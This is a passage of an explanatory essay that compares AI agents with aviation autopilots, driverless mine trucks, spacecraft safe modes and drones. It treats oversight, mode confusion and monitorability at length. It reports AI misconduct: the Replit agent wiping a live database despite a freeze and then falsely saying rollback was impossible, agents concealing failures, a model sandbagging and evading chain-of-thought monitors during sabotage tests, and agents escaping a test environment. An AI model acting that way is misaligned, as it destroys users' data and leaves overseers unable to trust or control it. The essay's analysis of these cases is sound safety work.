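Results in this field depend heavily on how they are measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same reasoning with two automatic methods, which found that it acknowledged the hint 69.7% and 82.6% of the time. Young reports that a 2025 Anthropic study of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found rates as low as 25%. These three figures can't establish a trend because the two studies used different models, hints and scoring.

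Other evidence suggests that some written reasoning contributes little to the answer. Young cites experiments in which researchers cut short or corrupted a model's reasoning and the model still reached the same answer. He also cites a 2026 study of models' internal activity, which found that they often settled on an answer early and then kept writing. Young suggests that answers omit things because developers reward models for correct final answers, which does not encourage them to mention an embarrassing source.

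Reasoning that omits a cause of the answer can still contain enough information for a person or another model monitoring it to catch bad behaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects what actually drove the answer.

### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Models can become harder to monitor as they improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. According to The Stack, OpenAI called the drop in monitorability a "substantial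 decrease," and it held across most output lengths.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

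These two findings are hard to interpret together. OpenAI monitors the chain of thought as well as the actions, so if the flags in that simulation depended partly on the reasoning, some of the drop could come from the model revealing less in its reasoning. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should weigh it alongside the limits of monitoring. The revision also clarifies that OpenAI measures how often a model thinks about its graders only by what the model writes down.

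Model design may affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read in future. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen before any words appear. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

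### Do explanations make people rely on the right answers?

An unfaithful explanation does harm only if somebody relies on it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

In a 2025 controlled experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made people rely on its answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the model also gave sources, people relied less on its wrong answers. A citation can expose a mistake to someone who opens it, but it reassures someone who only sees that it is there.

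Explanations that lead people to accept more of an assistant's answers, both right and wrong, can do more harm than good. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and explanations raise the share of right answers that people accept from 80% to 90%, and of wrong answers from 50% to 70%. Out of 1,000 answers, people now accept 810 right ones instead of 720, but also 70 wrong ones instead of 50. That is an improvement for trivia questions, but it may not be if the wrong answers include an instruction to delete a customer's records.

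Explanations help most when they make a wrong answer easier to spot. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the answer to change, improved the decisions people made with an AI system. For example, if an AI tells a clerk "I would have refused this refund if the ticket had been non-refundable", the clerk can check whether the ticket is refundable. If the AI instead wrote a paragraph about the refund policy, the clerk might agree with it without knowing what to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite a warning that people misread explanations because of their own biases and superficial features of the text.

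Expressions of doubt help as well. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the search engine began an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but", they agreed with it less and got more questions right. They still accepted some wrong answers.

An agent's expressions of doubt help only if they appear where it is more likely to be wrong. If it sounds equally unsure about everything, its user will learn to ignore them.

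### Mode confusion with an agent

People who encounter driverless haul trucks in mines can suffer mode confusion, just as pilots can. A user of an AI agent can be wrong about at least four things.

| State | What the user may wrongly believe | What an indicator could show |
|---|---|---|
| Planning or acting | The agent is only proposing changes | The setting that blocks it from making changes |
| Test or live system | The agent is working on a copy | The address of the connected database |
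| Permissions | An approval from last week has expired | The stored list of standing approvals |
| Context | The agent still has this morning's instruction | The text that the model received for its latest step |

The last row concerns the context, the text a model can take into account at one time. When a task outgrows it, the agent's software typically drops or summarises the older text, whereas an autopilot keeps its target altitude however long the flight lasts. A user who wrote "don't touch the billing folder" at nine o'clock may not know that the instruction was gone by eleven.

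An autopilot's mode is a stored value that determines what the aircraft does, even if the crew misreads it. An AI agent's "mode" may exist only as a sentence in the conversation. If a user types "from now on, only make suggestions", the software settings may not change, and the instruction works only as far as the model follows it. The user may therefore believe the agent is in a suggestion-only mode that does not exist.

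### The Replit database

Replit runs a service on which people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with it. By his account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing more without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

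When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". It also wrote that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. No software enforced it, so the agent could still delete records from the database. This was like a "keep out" sign on a factory gate with no interlock. An interlock here would have withheld the password to the live database until Lemkin lifted the freeze, and it would have worked however the model interpreted his instructions.

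The agent's account afterward was also an explanation when Lemkin needed an indicator, such as a list of backups that would show whether one existed. If he had believed the agent's false claim that the deletion was irreversible, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or given them up, and the claim would have done more damage than the deletion. The agent's statement that it "panicked" is harder to assess. A person might write that after such a mistake, but nobody measured anything inside the model that would confirm it. Dhanorkar and colleagues list the deletion among irreversible errors, as the agent had described it, although Lemkin got his data back.

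The case rests mainly on one user's posts, but Replit did not dispute the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also said it was working on a mode that would let the agent plan but not change anything. Both measures replace an instruction in words with a restriction that software enforces and a screen can display.

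### What is left of the classic remedies

Aviation addressed mode confusion and automation bias with better displays, cross-checks and training, all of which depended on someone being able to describe how the machine would behave. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, found that autopilots had grown piece by piece without a consistent overall model, and that the mode changes pilots found hardest had more possible paths through their logic. They proposed that designers first produce a model of the automation that an operator can understand, then derive both the software and the training from it.

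An explanation based on such a model would be true by construction. Agent developers can use this method for the permission system, the database connections and the switch between planning and acting, which are ordinary software, but not for the learned model.

Status displays therefore keep most of their value for showing what an agent is doing and what it is able to do, such as which files have changed, which database is connected and which approvals still stand. They are much less useful for showing what it will do next. An autopilot can show the altitude at which it will level off because it has already computed that altitude, whereas an agent's plan is another piece of generated text. Designers also need to keep these displays passive where possible, since another prompt to click through would add to approval fatigue.

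Cross-checks work if the evidence comes from a source other than the agent's own account, such as the bank's record of a payment. Mitchell and colleagues cite agents that misrepresented the output of their tools or concealed failures in their reports. Test results are stronger evidence than the agent's account but weaker than an outside record. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, but the same paper cites research on agents' repairs that passed their tests and still did not work.

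Adding a second person to monitor automation may help less than people expect. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. A second model might do better because it doesn't tire, but a monitor that depends on the first model's reasoning has less evidence to use as that reasoning becomes less revealing. OpenAI draws the same conclusion from Astra and calls for ways of auditing models beyond reading their chain of thought.

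The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group of students learned only that they could check the aid's instructions, another learned that they must, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how people come to make them. Out of six false instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively. Teaching students about the errors cut commission errors by a third compared with the first group, but no version of the training reduced omission errors.

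Half the students also saw the word "Verify" on screen with every instruction, and it made no difference. Chat services now similarly tell users that the system can make mistakes and ask them to check important information. The experiment suggests that such constant reminders won't change much, though today's users have had years to learn from bad experiences, while Skitka's students had about an hour.

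Models change too often for users to learn each one as pilots learn an autopilot. But users can learn once which words on the screen come from the software and which come from the model, and that a question such as "can this be restored?" needs an answer from the software. Even the best-trained group in Skitka's experiment, however, followed 43% of the false instructions with accurate gauges in front of them.

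## What do driverless mines show about machines with nobody at the controls?

Haul trucks in large open-pit mines can carry more than 300 tonnes of rock, and in Western Australia they were involved in five fatal accidents between 2000 and 2012. The first commercial fleets of driverless haul trucks started work in Chile and Australia in 2008. By 2022 about 1,070 driverless trucks were running worldwide, two thirds of them in Australia, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*.

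### How a driverless mine works

Surveyors first make a digital map of the mine, with its roads, loading areas and dumps. Control software then gives each truck a job and a path, and reserves a stretch of road that no other driverless truck may use at the same time.

People still drive water carts, graders, bulldozers and light vehicles on the same roads as the driverless trucks. Each of these vehicles broadcasts its position and carries a screen that shows the trucks and the stretches of road they have reserved. The system projects a safety zone around each vehicle, and a truck brakes if its path would cross one. The trucks also have laser and radar sensors to detect obstacles missing from the map, such as a fallen rock. A vehicle without the tracking equipment may enter only with an escort. If a truck loses the wireless network, it stops.

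People in a control room still run driverless mine trucks. One controller described looking after about 25 trucks on average. Controllers set speed limits when roads are wet, clear trucks to pass obstacles and reassign them when their assignments no longer make sense. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that controllers are scarce and prone to burnout, and cite research in which some went up to six hours without a break. Some of the strain has moved from drivers to controllers, and a log of truck incidents doesn't record it.

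### What one mine recorded

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied a mine in Western Australia as it replaced its drivers. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. Pascoe and colleagues read 1,223 reports from the financial years 2014 to 2018 and found 998 that involved a haul truck. The reports had no standard categories, so the researchers assigned each one an incident type and a hazard based on its description. Their full results, in the World Safety Organization's *World Safety Journal* (2022), include the counts below, and the last two rates are calculated from those counts.

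| | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
| These injuries per million hours | 233 | 6 |
| Other incidents per million hours | 735 | 860 |
| Most common hazard | Driver unaware of the situation (25%) | Wet or slippery road (27%) |

The overall incident rate was about 10% lower for driverless trucks, which is weak evidence that they are less prone to incidents. If incidents happen independently, the data are consistent with a rate anywhere from 21% lower to 1% higher.

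The fall in injuries is far too large to be chance. Back, shoulder and neck injuries were the most common, because drivers sat for long periods, drove over rough roads and felt the jolt when an excavator dropped rock into the tray. Driverless trucks expose nobody to these conditions. The three people hurt by driverless trucks were all servicing or testing them, like many of the workers in the factory-robot studies. One of the three put a hand into a spinning laser sensor that looked still.

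Automation made accidents at this mine less harmful on average, which contradicts the claim that it makes them more serious. But the study has no finer measure of severity, and it can't show how often a rare disaster might happen.

The hazards changed because driverless trucks handle the road differently. A driver can see rain, slow down and warn the others by radio, but a driverless truck can't see that a road is wet, so somebody has to set a lower speed limit for it. Haul trucks with drivers failed to give way to each other 74 times, but driverless trucks never failed to, because the software reserves the road for each truck.

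Excluding injuries, driverless trucks had more incidents per hour than trucks with drivers. This may reflect differences in what gets recorded. In 135 of the 432 driverless incidents, the system detected a possible collision, as it is designed to do, whereas a driver who brakes for a grader may never report it. Elsewhere in the state, a light vehicle passed within 10 metres of a driverless truck that had stopped for it. The light vehicle's driver told nobody, and the mine found out from the truck's recordings.

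The mine's own filing, by contrast, made the safety record look much better than it was. Staff had labelled a significant portion of the driverless incidents "financial" instead of "safety", so the researchers' first search missed them. A manager who looked only at safety reports would have missed them too.

The study's figures also conflict. Its yearly rates for the whole site fall from 589 incidents per million hours to 51, with a peak of 858, but its average for the whole period is 921. An average can't be higher than the highest yearly rate, so the widely quoted 91% fall needs checking before anyone relies on it.

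The mining companies report larger reductions in collisions and near misses. BHP says Jimblebar has had 75% fewer collisions than its mines without driverless trucks. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at the others, though the driverless sites are mostly Australian and may differ in other ways. The possible collisions detected at Jimblebar come to about 270 per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's driverless rate. The two companies are evidently counting different things, so their rates can be compared only within each company.

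### A turn that was only on the map

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's mine regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-time collision at Jimblebar in August 2014.

A controller directed a driverless truck to turn right and drive a loop to a position under an excavator. The intersection and the loop were in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its screen could show the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. When he realised, he tried to get out of the way. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and couldn't stop in time, and the two collided. The cart's driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

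This was an interaction failure, since no part of the truck had broken. The regulator attributed it to inadequate procedures for changing roads in the control system. A human truck driver might have taken the same unmarked turn, but the two drivers could have talked by radio.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the state's public database for incidents from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 53 with driverless trucks. The most common type, with 18 incidents, was a vehicle with a driver entering a truck's reserved path. Seven of those ended in a collision. Several drivers had misread the screen or were looking at it instead of the road.

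### Stopped trucks that drove off

DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) concerns two trucks that stopped after a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. DMIRS was the regulator's name at the time. The near miss, in December 2019, happened in five steps:

1. Staff thought the two trucks had lost contact with the network. In fact, other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and a safety zone was holding the trucks in place.
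2. Staff sent two workers to drive the trucks away by hand.
3. Staff also gave instructions to switch off the other vehicles in the area.
4. As the workers reached the trucks, somebody switched off the last of those vehicles, and the safety zone disappeared.
5. The trucks went back to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

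The workers confused the trucks' modes. The trucks were in "exception" mode, a temporary hold, rather than "suspended" mode, in which people may approach. Lights on the outside of each truck showed its mode, but the workers did not notice them. DMIRS suggests that earlier network problems may have made the workers less alert to the danger.

The trucks in "exception" mode looked safe because they were not moving, but a change to another vehicle could restart them. They were therefore not in a safe state, which has to last until somebody deliberately ends it.

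Other accidents happened when trucks restarted. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, according to Mining Monthly, an excavator operator climbed out of the cab after communications failed. Communications resumed while the operator was returning, and a truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. At the Christmas Creek iron ore mine in 2019, a truck stopped when it lost its connection. When the connection returned, the truck detected a parked truck behind it but still reversed into it. The company's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed.

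### Two trucks in the rain

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Pascoe and colleagues found that trucks often slid out of their lanes when they braked hard after losing their network connection, and wet roads made this worse.

In March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar in heavy rain when an empty one slid out of its lane into the path of a loaded one. Mining Technology gives their speeds as 14 and 27 kilometres an hour. The regulator's director of mine safety said BHP had not limited the trucks' speed for the unexpected rain, and the regulator ordered improvements. Nobody was hurt because no workers were nearby, but the same slide towards a light vehicle could have killed its driver.

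### Billions of tonnes without a reported injury

Caterpillar describes a much cleaner record. In *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024), it announced that its driverless trucks had hauled more than 8.6 billion tonnes in over 11 years with no reported injuries "resulting from the mining trucks operating autonomously". Komatsu's driverless trucks had hauled more than 11.5 billion tonnes by April 2026, according to International Mining's *Komatsu commissions 1,000 autonomous ultra-class trucks* (2026), but that announcement includes no claim about injuries.

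Caterpillar's claim and the incident reports can both be true because the claim covers much less. It excludes collisions that hurt nobody, such as the one at Goonyella, which involved a Caterpillar truck. It probably also excludes injuries to technicians servicing a truck, since the truck is not operating autonomously then. WorkSafe WA doesn't name the maker of the truck in the water cart driver's accident, but if it was Caterpillar, the claim would hold only if the company attributes his injury to the unmarked road or had no report of it.

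The claim is still substantial, because 8.6 billion tonnes is about 23 to 45 million loads at 190 to 370 tonnes each. If the record is complete, the true rate of such injuries is probably below one in 7 million loads, by the same calculation as for clean trials of an agent. But tonnage doesn't measure how often people were near the trucks. If two trucks collide with nobody nearby, the injury count doesn't change, however badly the software performed.

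### What kept people safe

The driverless trucks had plenty of accidents, including collisions and slides, but they hurt few people, mainly because few people were in or near them. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends three protections that explain much of why so few were hurt: separating driverless vehicles from people where possible, restricting access to authorised staff, and using systems that fail to a safe state.

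Underground loaders show how much it helps to keep people away from driverless machines. At most mines that use them, an operator fills the bucket by remote control and the loader drives itself to the dump. Mines normally keep all other vehicles and pedestrians out of the area while it works. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these loaders and attribute this at least partly to the isolation. But people have sometimes started a loader while somebody was in another part of the closed area.

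A rule telling people to stay out of a machine's path is weaker than a system that stops the machine when they enter it. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019, a trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station. The mine had a rule against driving other machines into an active bulldozer's strip, but no collision-avoidance system was running. An excavator strayed into one of the strips while the trainee was diagnosing a fault on another bulldozer. The bulldozer there reversed into the excavator, then hit it several more times as it kept driving toward its programmed position. It stopped after about 14 seconds, when it lost traction and its control system registered a fault. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

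### Which of these safeguards an internet agent has

An AI agent that works on the open internet has only a partial safe state, and it lacks the other two safeguards, a closed site and control over who enters.

Stopping an agent is usually easier than stopping a truck, because an agent has no momentum. But it can leave a job half done, for example with some of a company's records in the old database and the rest in the new one. It also has the restart problem. Suppose a user pauses an agent that is booking a trip, books the hotel herself and resumes the agent the next morning. If it goes back to its last instruction, as the two trucks did, it will book a second room. A developer could reduce the risk by making the agent check what has changed before it acts. For a pause that should last, withdrawing the agent's passwords is closer to "suspended" than leaving it waiting for a reply.

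A closed site is harder to provide for an AI agent. Surveyors can map a mine and update the map when a road moves, although the unmarked turn shows that the change also has to be marked on the ground. Nobody can do this for the web, where millions of people change pages without telling the agent's operator. A company can limit an agent to a few internal systems, but that boundary has to withstand more than a mine's does, because an agent may look for a way out. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, whereas the Wilpinjong bulldozer kept pushing against an obstacle and never looked for a way around it.

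Nobody controls who comes into contact with an AI agent on the open internet. A mine trains the people who may come near its trucks and gives them a screen that shows where each truck is going. The people who receive an agent's emails or run the websites it uses have no such screen and may not know they are dealing with an agent. They can also affect what it does, since anyone who publishes a web page can write text that the agent may read.

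## What do spacecraft and military drones show about machines beyond their operators' reach?

Nobody can walk up to a spacecraft the way a mine worker can walk up to a stuck truck. A radio signal takes between three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so a controller's response to a problem there arrives at least six minutes after the problem occurs. The European lander Schiaparelli was due to fall from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground in less than six minutes. Signals reach satellites near Earth almost at once, but only while a ground station is in range. The Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi passed within reach of its main control station five times a day.

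### Safe mode and command checking

Safe mode is a spacecraft's equivalent of the stopped truck. When the onboard software detects a serious problem, it stops the mission's work and tries to keep the spacecraft safe until people can help. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, describes the steps. Hitomi switched to its backup sensors, control computer and thrusters. If it was turning faster than 0.08 degrees a second, it fired the thrusters to slow down. It then searched for the Sun, rotating about one axis after another if necessary, pointed its solar panels towards the Sun and waited for commands.

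A truck stays safe once it has stopped, but a spacecraft has to keep its solar panels in sunlight or its battery runs down. A spacecraft's safe mode therefore depends on working sensors, software and thrusters.

The other protection is to check commands before sending them. Controllers run new commands on a simulator and have other engineers review them, because a bad command can turn the antenna away from Earth and leave them unable to send a correction.

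Both protections failed on SOHO, a solar observatory that NASA ran with the European Space Agency (ESA). The ground team had modified its procedures to cut costs and lose less observing time. One modified procedure lacked a command to switch an automatic function back on, because the person who edited it did not know the command was needed. The simulator could not have helped much, since nobody had updated it to match the software on the spacecraft. In June 1998, while recovering SOHO from safe mode, the team misdiagnosed which gyroscope was faulty and lost contact for four months. The team had recovered SOHO from safe mode twice before, and the accident report concluded that those successes had made it overconfident.

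### Leveson's five losses

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared SOHO with four other cases in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004) to find what they had in common. She worked mainly from the official accident reports.

| Mission | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Ariane 5 rocket, 1996 | Guidance software from the slower Ariane 4 met a number too large for it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence |
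| SOHO, 1998 | Faulty commands and a hurried recovery from safe mode |
| Milstar satellite, 1999 | An engineer mistyped a constant, and the rocket's upper stage left the satellite in a useless orbit |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | A ground file gave thruster data in English units instead of metric ones, and the craft flew too low into the atmosphere |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | The software probably took a jolt from the opening legs for touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres up |

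Leveson argues that software accidents usually happen because the designers intended the wrong thing and the program did it, and rarely because the software stopped working. The Polar Lander's engineers knew that the legs produced a false signal when they opened, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the programmers did not allow for it.

Her general point holds, but she applies it slightly too broadly by extending it to all five cases except perhaps Milstar. The Climate Orbiter's developers said that their specification did require metric units and that they had overlooked a conversion factor buried in an older equation. If so, the program violated its specification. Another account holds that nobody had specified the units.

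Ariane 5 also shows why a spare computer is a poor defence against a design mistake. The rocket carried two guidance computers in case one broke. Both ran the same program and received the same unexpected number, so both shut down, as designed. The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off, and Ariane 5 did not need it, but engineers had kept it for consistency with Ariane 4. Two copies of an AI agent running on the same model are likewise poor checks on each other.

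Several organisational causes recur. Managers cut the staff who checked software because the software had not caused trouble before. Responsibility was so spread out that nobody understood the whole process. Before the Milstar launch, an engineer at the launch site noticed that readings from the rocket on its pad showed no rotation, although the rocket was turning with the Earth. She left a voice message with the company that had set the constant. The people there who could have explained the reading never spoke to her directly, and the launch went ahead.

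Testing often left out the conditions or values that later caused the failure. Ariane 5's engineers simulated the flight with Ariane 4's trajectory. Milstar's testers used default constants instead of the ones loaded for flight.

Leveson chose accidents in which software had played a part, so her study can't show that software makes spacecraft less safe. She has no count of the missions that shared these weaknesses and succeeded. Her study lists ways that competent organisations overlook design mistakes, and three later losses provide a check on the list.

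### DART: a backup that shared the fault

NASA launched DART in April 2005 to show that a spacecraft could find and approach a satellite by itself. Its designers gave it no way to receive commands from the ground, which they considered consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes how the $110 million mission ended in a slow collision with its target.

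DART's software estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the estimate with sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from a GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, so each new estimate drifted from the measurements too, and the software reset itself about every three minutes. The bad data made DART fire its thrusters far too often, and controllers could see the fuel running out but could not intervene.

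The bad data also made DART miss the region of space where it should have switched on accurate distance measurement. The region was a sphere 6.3 metres in radius, and DART passed less than two metres outside it. It kept steering accurately towards the satellite but had no accurate measurement of its distance.

DART had a collision avoidance system, which activated 83 seconds before the collision, but it relied on data from the same faulty navigation software. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 metres a second, while its software calculated that the satellite was 130 metres away and receding. A safeguard is much less useful when it depends on data from the system it is meant to check. NASA's investigators recommended that such spacecraft carry collision sensors completely independent of their main navigation.

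DART's software did not meet its specification, which required it to tolerate speed errors of up to two metres a second. The team had known about the receiver's bias but had not installed the correction. Shortly before launch, the team also changed how heavily the software weighted its own estimate against the measurements, and skipped the full tests to keep to the schedule. The simulator assumed a perfect receiver, so it could not have revealed the bias. According to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006), the board's chairman, Scott Croomes, told reporters that removing any one of several errors would have prevented the failure.

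### Hitomi: a safe mode that did the damage

Hitomi broke up in March 2016, five weeks after launch. It had cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*. JAXA reconstructed the loss from radio data and simulations:

1. Hitomi turned towards a new target. Its star tracker, a camera that works out direction from the stars, dropped out moments after restarting.
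2. That left a temporary error in the software's estimate of rotation. The software calculated that the satellite was turning at about 22 degrees an hour when it was still, and made it turn the other way to compensate.
3. The star tracker recovered and gave the true direction. The software rejected it, because engineers had told it to ignore any reading more than one degree from its own estimate.
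4. Hitomi turned away from the Sun for about six hours while the spinning wheels that steer it neared their limit.
5. The software switched to safe mode and fired the thrusters to stop the rotation. They sped it up until the solar panels tore off.

The thrusters worked against the satellite because of a mistake made four weeks earlier. Engineers had extended a long instrument boom, which changed the satellite's balance, so the thrusters needed new settings. One program produced a table containing negative numbers, which the operator had to make positive by hand before entering them into another program, but he did not. He had used both programs but had never done this task, and neither program had a manual. The contractor's staff then misunderstood a spoken request to run the settings through the simulator, and JAXA ordered the upload without checking that the simulation had been run.

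The wrong settings were on board from 28 February but had no effect until 26 March, because Hitomi did not need them before it entered safe mode. A fault in a safety barrier can stay hidden until that barrier is the only one left.

Hitomi's designers had also weakened its fault detection to protect observing time. They left out a separate sun sensor that could have detected that the satellite was pointing the wrong way, because the sensor's field of view was narrower than the range of normal pointing and it might have triggered safe mode unnecessarily. Three passes over stations in Spain and Australia returned data showing the problem before the breakup, but controllers had planned those contacts only to measure the satellite's distance.

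The software followed its specification and settings. Much of what led to the loss is on Leveson's list, including poorly defined responsibility and a missed simulation. No one had discussed the change of settings in the more than 60 planning meetings before launch.

### Schiaparelli: an altitude below zero

Schiaparelli was an ESA test lander that reached Mars in October 2016, seven months after launch. In *ExoMars 2016*, Tolker-Nielsen (2017) summarises the inquiry he chaired as ESA's inspector general.

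When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor set a flag showing that it had reached its limit. Engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer, and the software kept adding up rotation at the maximum rate the whole time. As a result, its estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

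The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted this slanting distance into a height by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's tilt. For a tilt of 165 degrees the cosine is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes a height of about −3.6 kilometres. The software released the parachute and started the landing engines. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the engines fired for three seconds instead of 30. The lander fell the remaining 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres an hour.

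The software had detected that the radar and the rotation sensor disagreed. Its designers had considered only a radar fault as the cause, and since the lander could not land without the radar, they had programmed the software to use the radar reading anyway after five seconds. It had no instruction to check whether the tilt was plausible or to reject a negative height. The inquiry found that the software performed as expected.

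Tolker-Nielsen adds that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and that nobody would then have found the other flaws. A successful mission can thus have the same design weaknesses as a failed one, without an inquiry to reveal them.

| Spacecraft | What the software calculated | What was happening | Did the software meet its specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
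| DART | Target 130 metres away and receding | Collision | No, it tolerated much less sensor error than required |
| Hitomi | Pointing correctly | Turning away from the Sun | Yes, but with wrong thruster settings |
| Schiaparelli | Below the ground | 3.7 kilometres up | Yes, but the specification lacked basic checks |

In all three cases the software acted on an internal estimate that had become wrong, and on Hitomi and Schiaparelli a working sensor gave a conflicting reading. An AI agent's context can similarly become wrong, for example when a summary records a backup that doesn't exist. The remedy from spaceflight is to compare the record with an independent reading before an irreversible step, and to decide in advance what to do if they disagree.

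### Remote Agent

Those three spacecraft followed sequences and rules that engineers had written for each stage of the mission. NASA's Remote Agent, which ran the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of a week in May 1999, was much closer to an AI agent, because people gave it goals and it worked out the actions.

It had three parts. A planner took goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine, and made a timetable that stayed within limits on power and pointing. An executive turned the timetable into commands and adjusted it when a step ran late. A diagnosis program compared the sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, inferred which component had probably failed and suggested a repair. The probe was nearly 100 million kilometres away, so a signal took more than ten minutes to travel there and back.

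On the second day, controllers noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine when it should have. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other. One had checked for a message, found none and paused until the next one arrived. The message came in the instant between the check and the pause, so nothing restarted that part.

Ground tests had never hit that instant. Each part of the program followed fixed rules, but the order in which the parts ran could vary, so the same goals could lead to different results.

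The probe was unharmed, and controllers could switch Remote Agent off and return control to the ordinary flight software, which was still on board. They worked out the fault from the data the probe had sent, and on 21 May they gave Remote Agent a shorter set of tasks. It completed them and coped with simulated failures, including a thruster that would not fire and a sensor that gave false readings.

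NASA researchers had come close to preventing the fault. In 1997 they had examined a different section of the executive from the one that failed, using model checking, in which a computer explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. They found five timing errors, one of which had the same form as the fault in flight.

The fault in Remote Agent was in ordinary software that coordinated several activities, not in its planning or diagnosis. AI agents also run on software of that kind. Developers can model-check the code that handles an agent's parallel tasks, approvals and restarts, whatever language model they connect to it, but model checking would not work on the language model itself.

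### The drives that Claude planned

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had planned two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover followed these routes for 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude studied pictures and height data from orbit, then wrote waypoints in the rover's command language, work that JPL's engineers normally do themselves.

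Before sending the plans to Mars, JPL ran the commands through a detailed simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Engineers also reviewed the routes and made small changes, partly because they had pictures from the rover's cameras that showed sand ripples more clearly than the images from orbit. On Mars, the rover's navigation software could still steer around obstacles.

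Two successful drives are almost no evidence of how often such plans would fail, and both JPL and Anthropic had reason to publicise the result. The procedure is more informative. Claude proposed a plan, a simulator that did not depend on Claude tested it, and people with better pictures had hours to object. JAXA's contractor skipped the simulator test. That test works because a drive is easy to simulate, but a company can't simulate how a customer will react to an email.

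### Drones that lose contact

The pilots of large military drones such as the Predator sit at consoles on the ground, sometimes on another continent. If the radio link breaks, the drone follows a lost-link plan that the crew loaded in advance. Typically it climbs to a set height, flies a chosen route and circles until contact returns. Like safe mode, the plan depends on the rest of the machine working.

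In April 2006 a Predator B drone that US border officials were flying crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot's console had frozen, so he took control from the one beside it, which a colleague had been using for the camera. When he took over, a lever that had adjusted the camera became the engine's fuel control, and it was in the position that shut off the fuel. The pilot had not matched the levers on the two consoles first, as his checklist required. The crew saw the drone losing height, didn't know why, and switched off their transmitter so that the drone would follow its lost-link plan and climb. The plan depended on a working engine, so the drone could not climb. Nobody was hurt.

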